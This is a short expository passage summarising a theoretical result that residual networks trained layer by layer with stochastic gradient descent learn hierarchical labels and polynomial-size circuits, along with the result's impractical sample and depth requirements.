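Gradient training can also benefit from a record of a function's intermediate results. In Daniely (2026), *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, each example comes with many yes-or-no labels. Some are simple functions of the input, and each of the others is a simple function of simpler labels. The learner doesn't know which labels are simple or how they depend on one another. The network is residual, meaning that each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Daniely proved that stochastic gradient descent, training this network one layer at a time, learns all the labels from polynomially many examples.

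The result covers any circuit of polynomial size, including cryptographic ones, as long as the labels include the values of the gates. The circuit is still learnable if each label is instead a majority vote over randomly chosen gates at the same depth, provided there are enough such labels.

The proof solves a problem that arose earlier with chains of steep components, where small errors grow from layer to layer. Once the network predicts a label correctly, further layers push the prediction closer to exactly 1 or −1, much as each gate in a digital circuit restores its signal. The network then computes the next labels from nearly exact inputs.

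The guarantee is polynomial but far from practical. For the binary tree over 64 bits, with all 63 component values as labels, the theorem requires more than 70,000 layers. With its remaining constants set to 1, it needs about 10^39 examples to guarantee an error of 0.01. The theorem also requires every example to have all of its labels. Daniely points out that a training image usually has only one, such as "dog" but not "animal", and leaves that case to future work.
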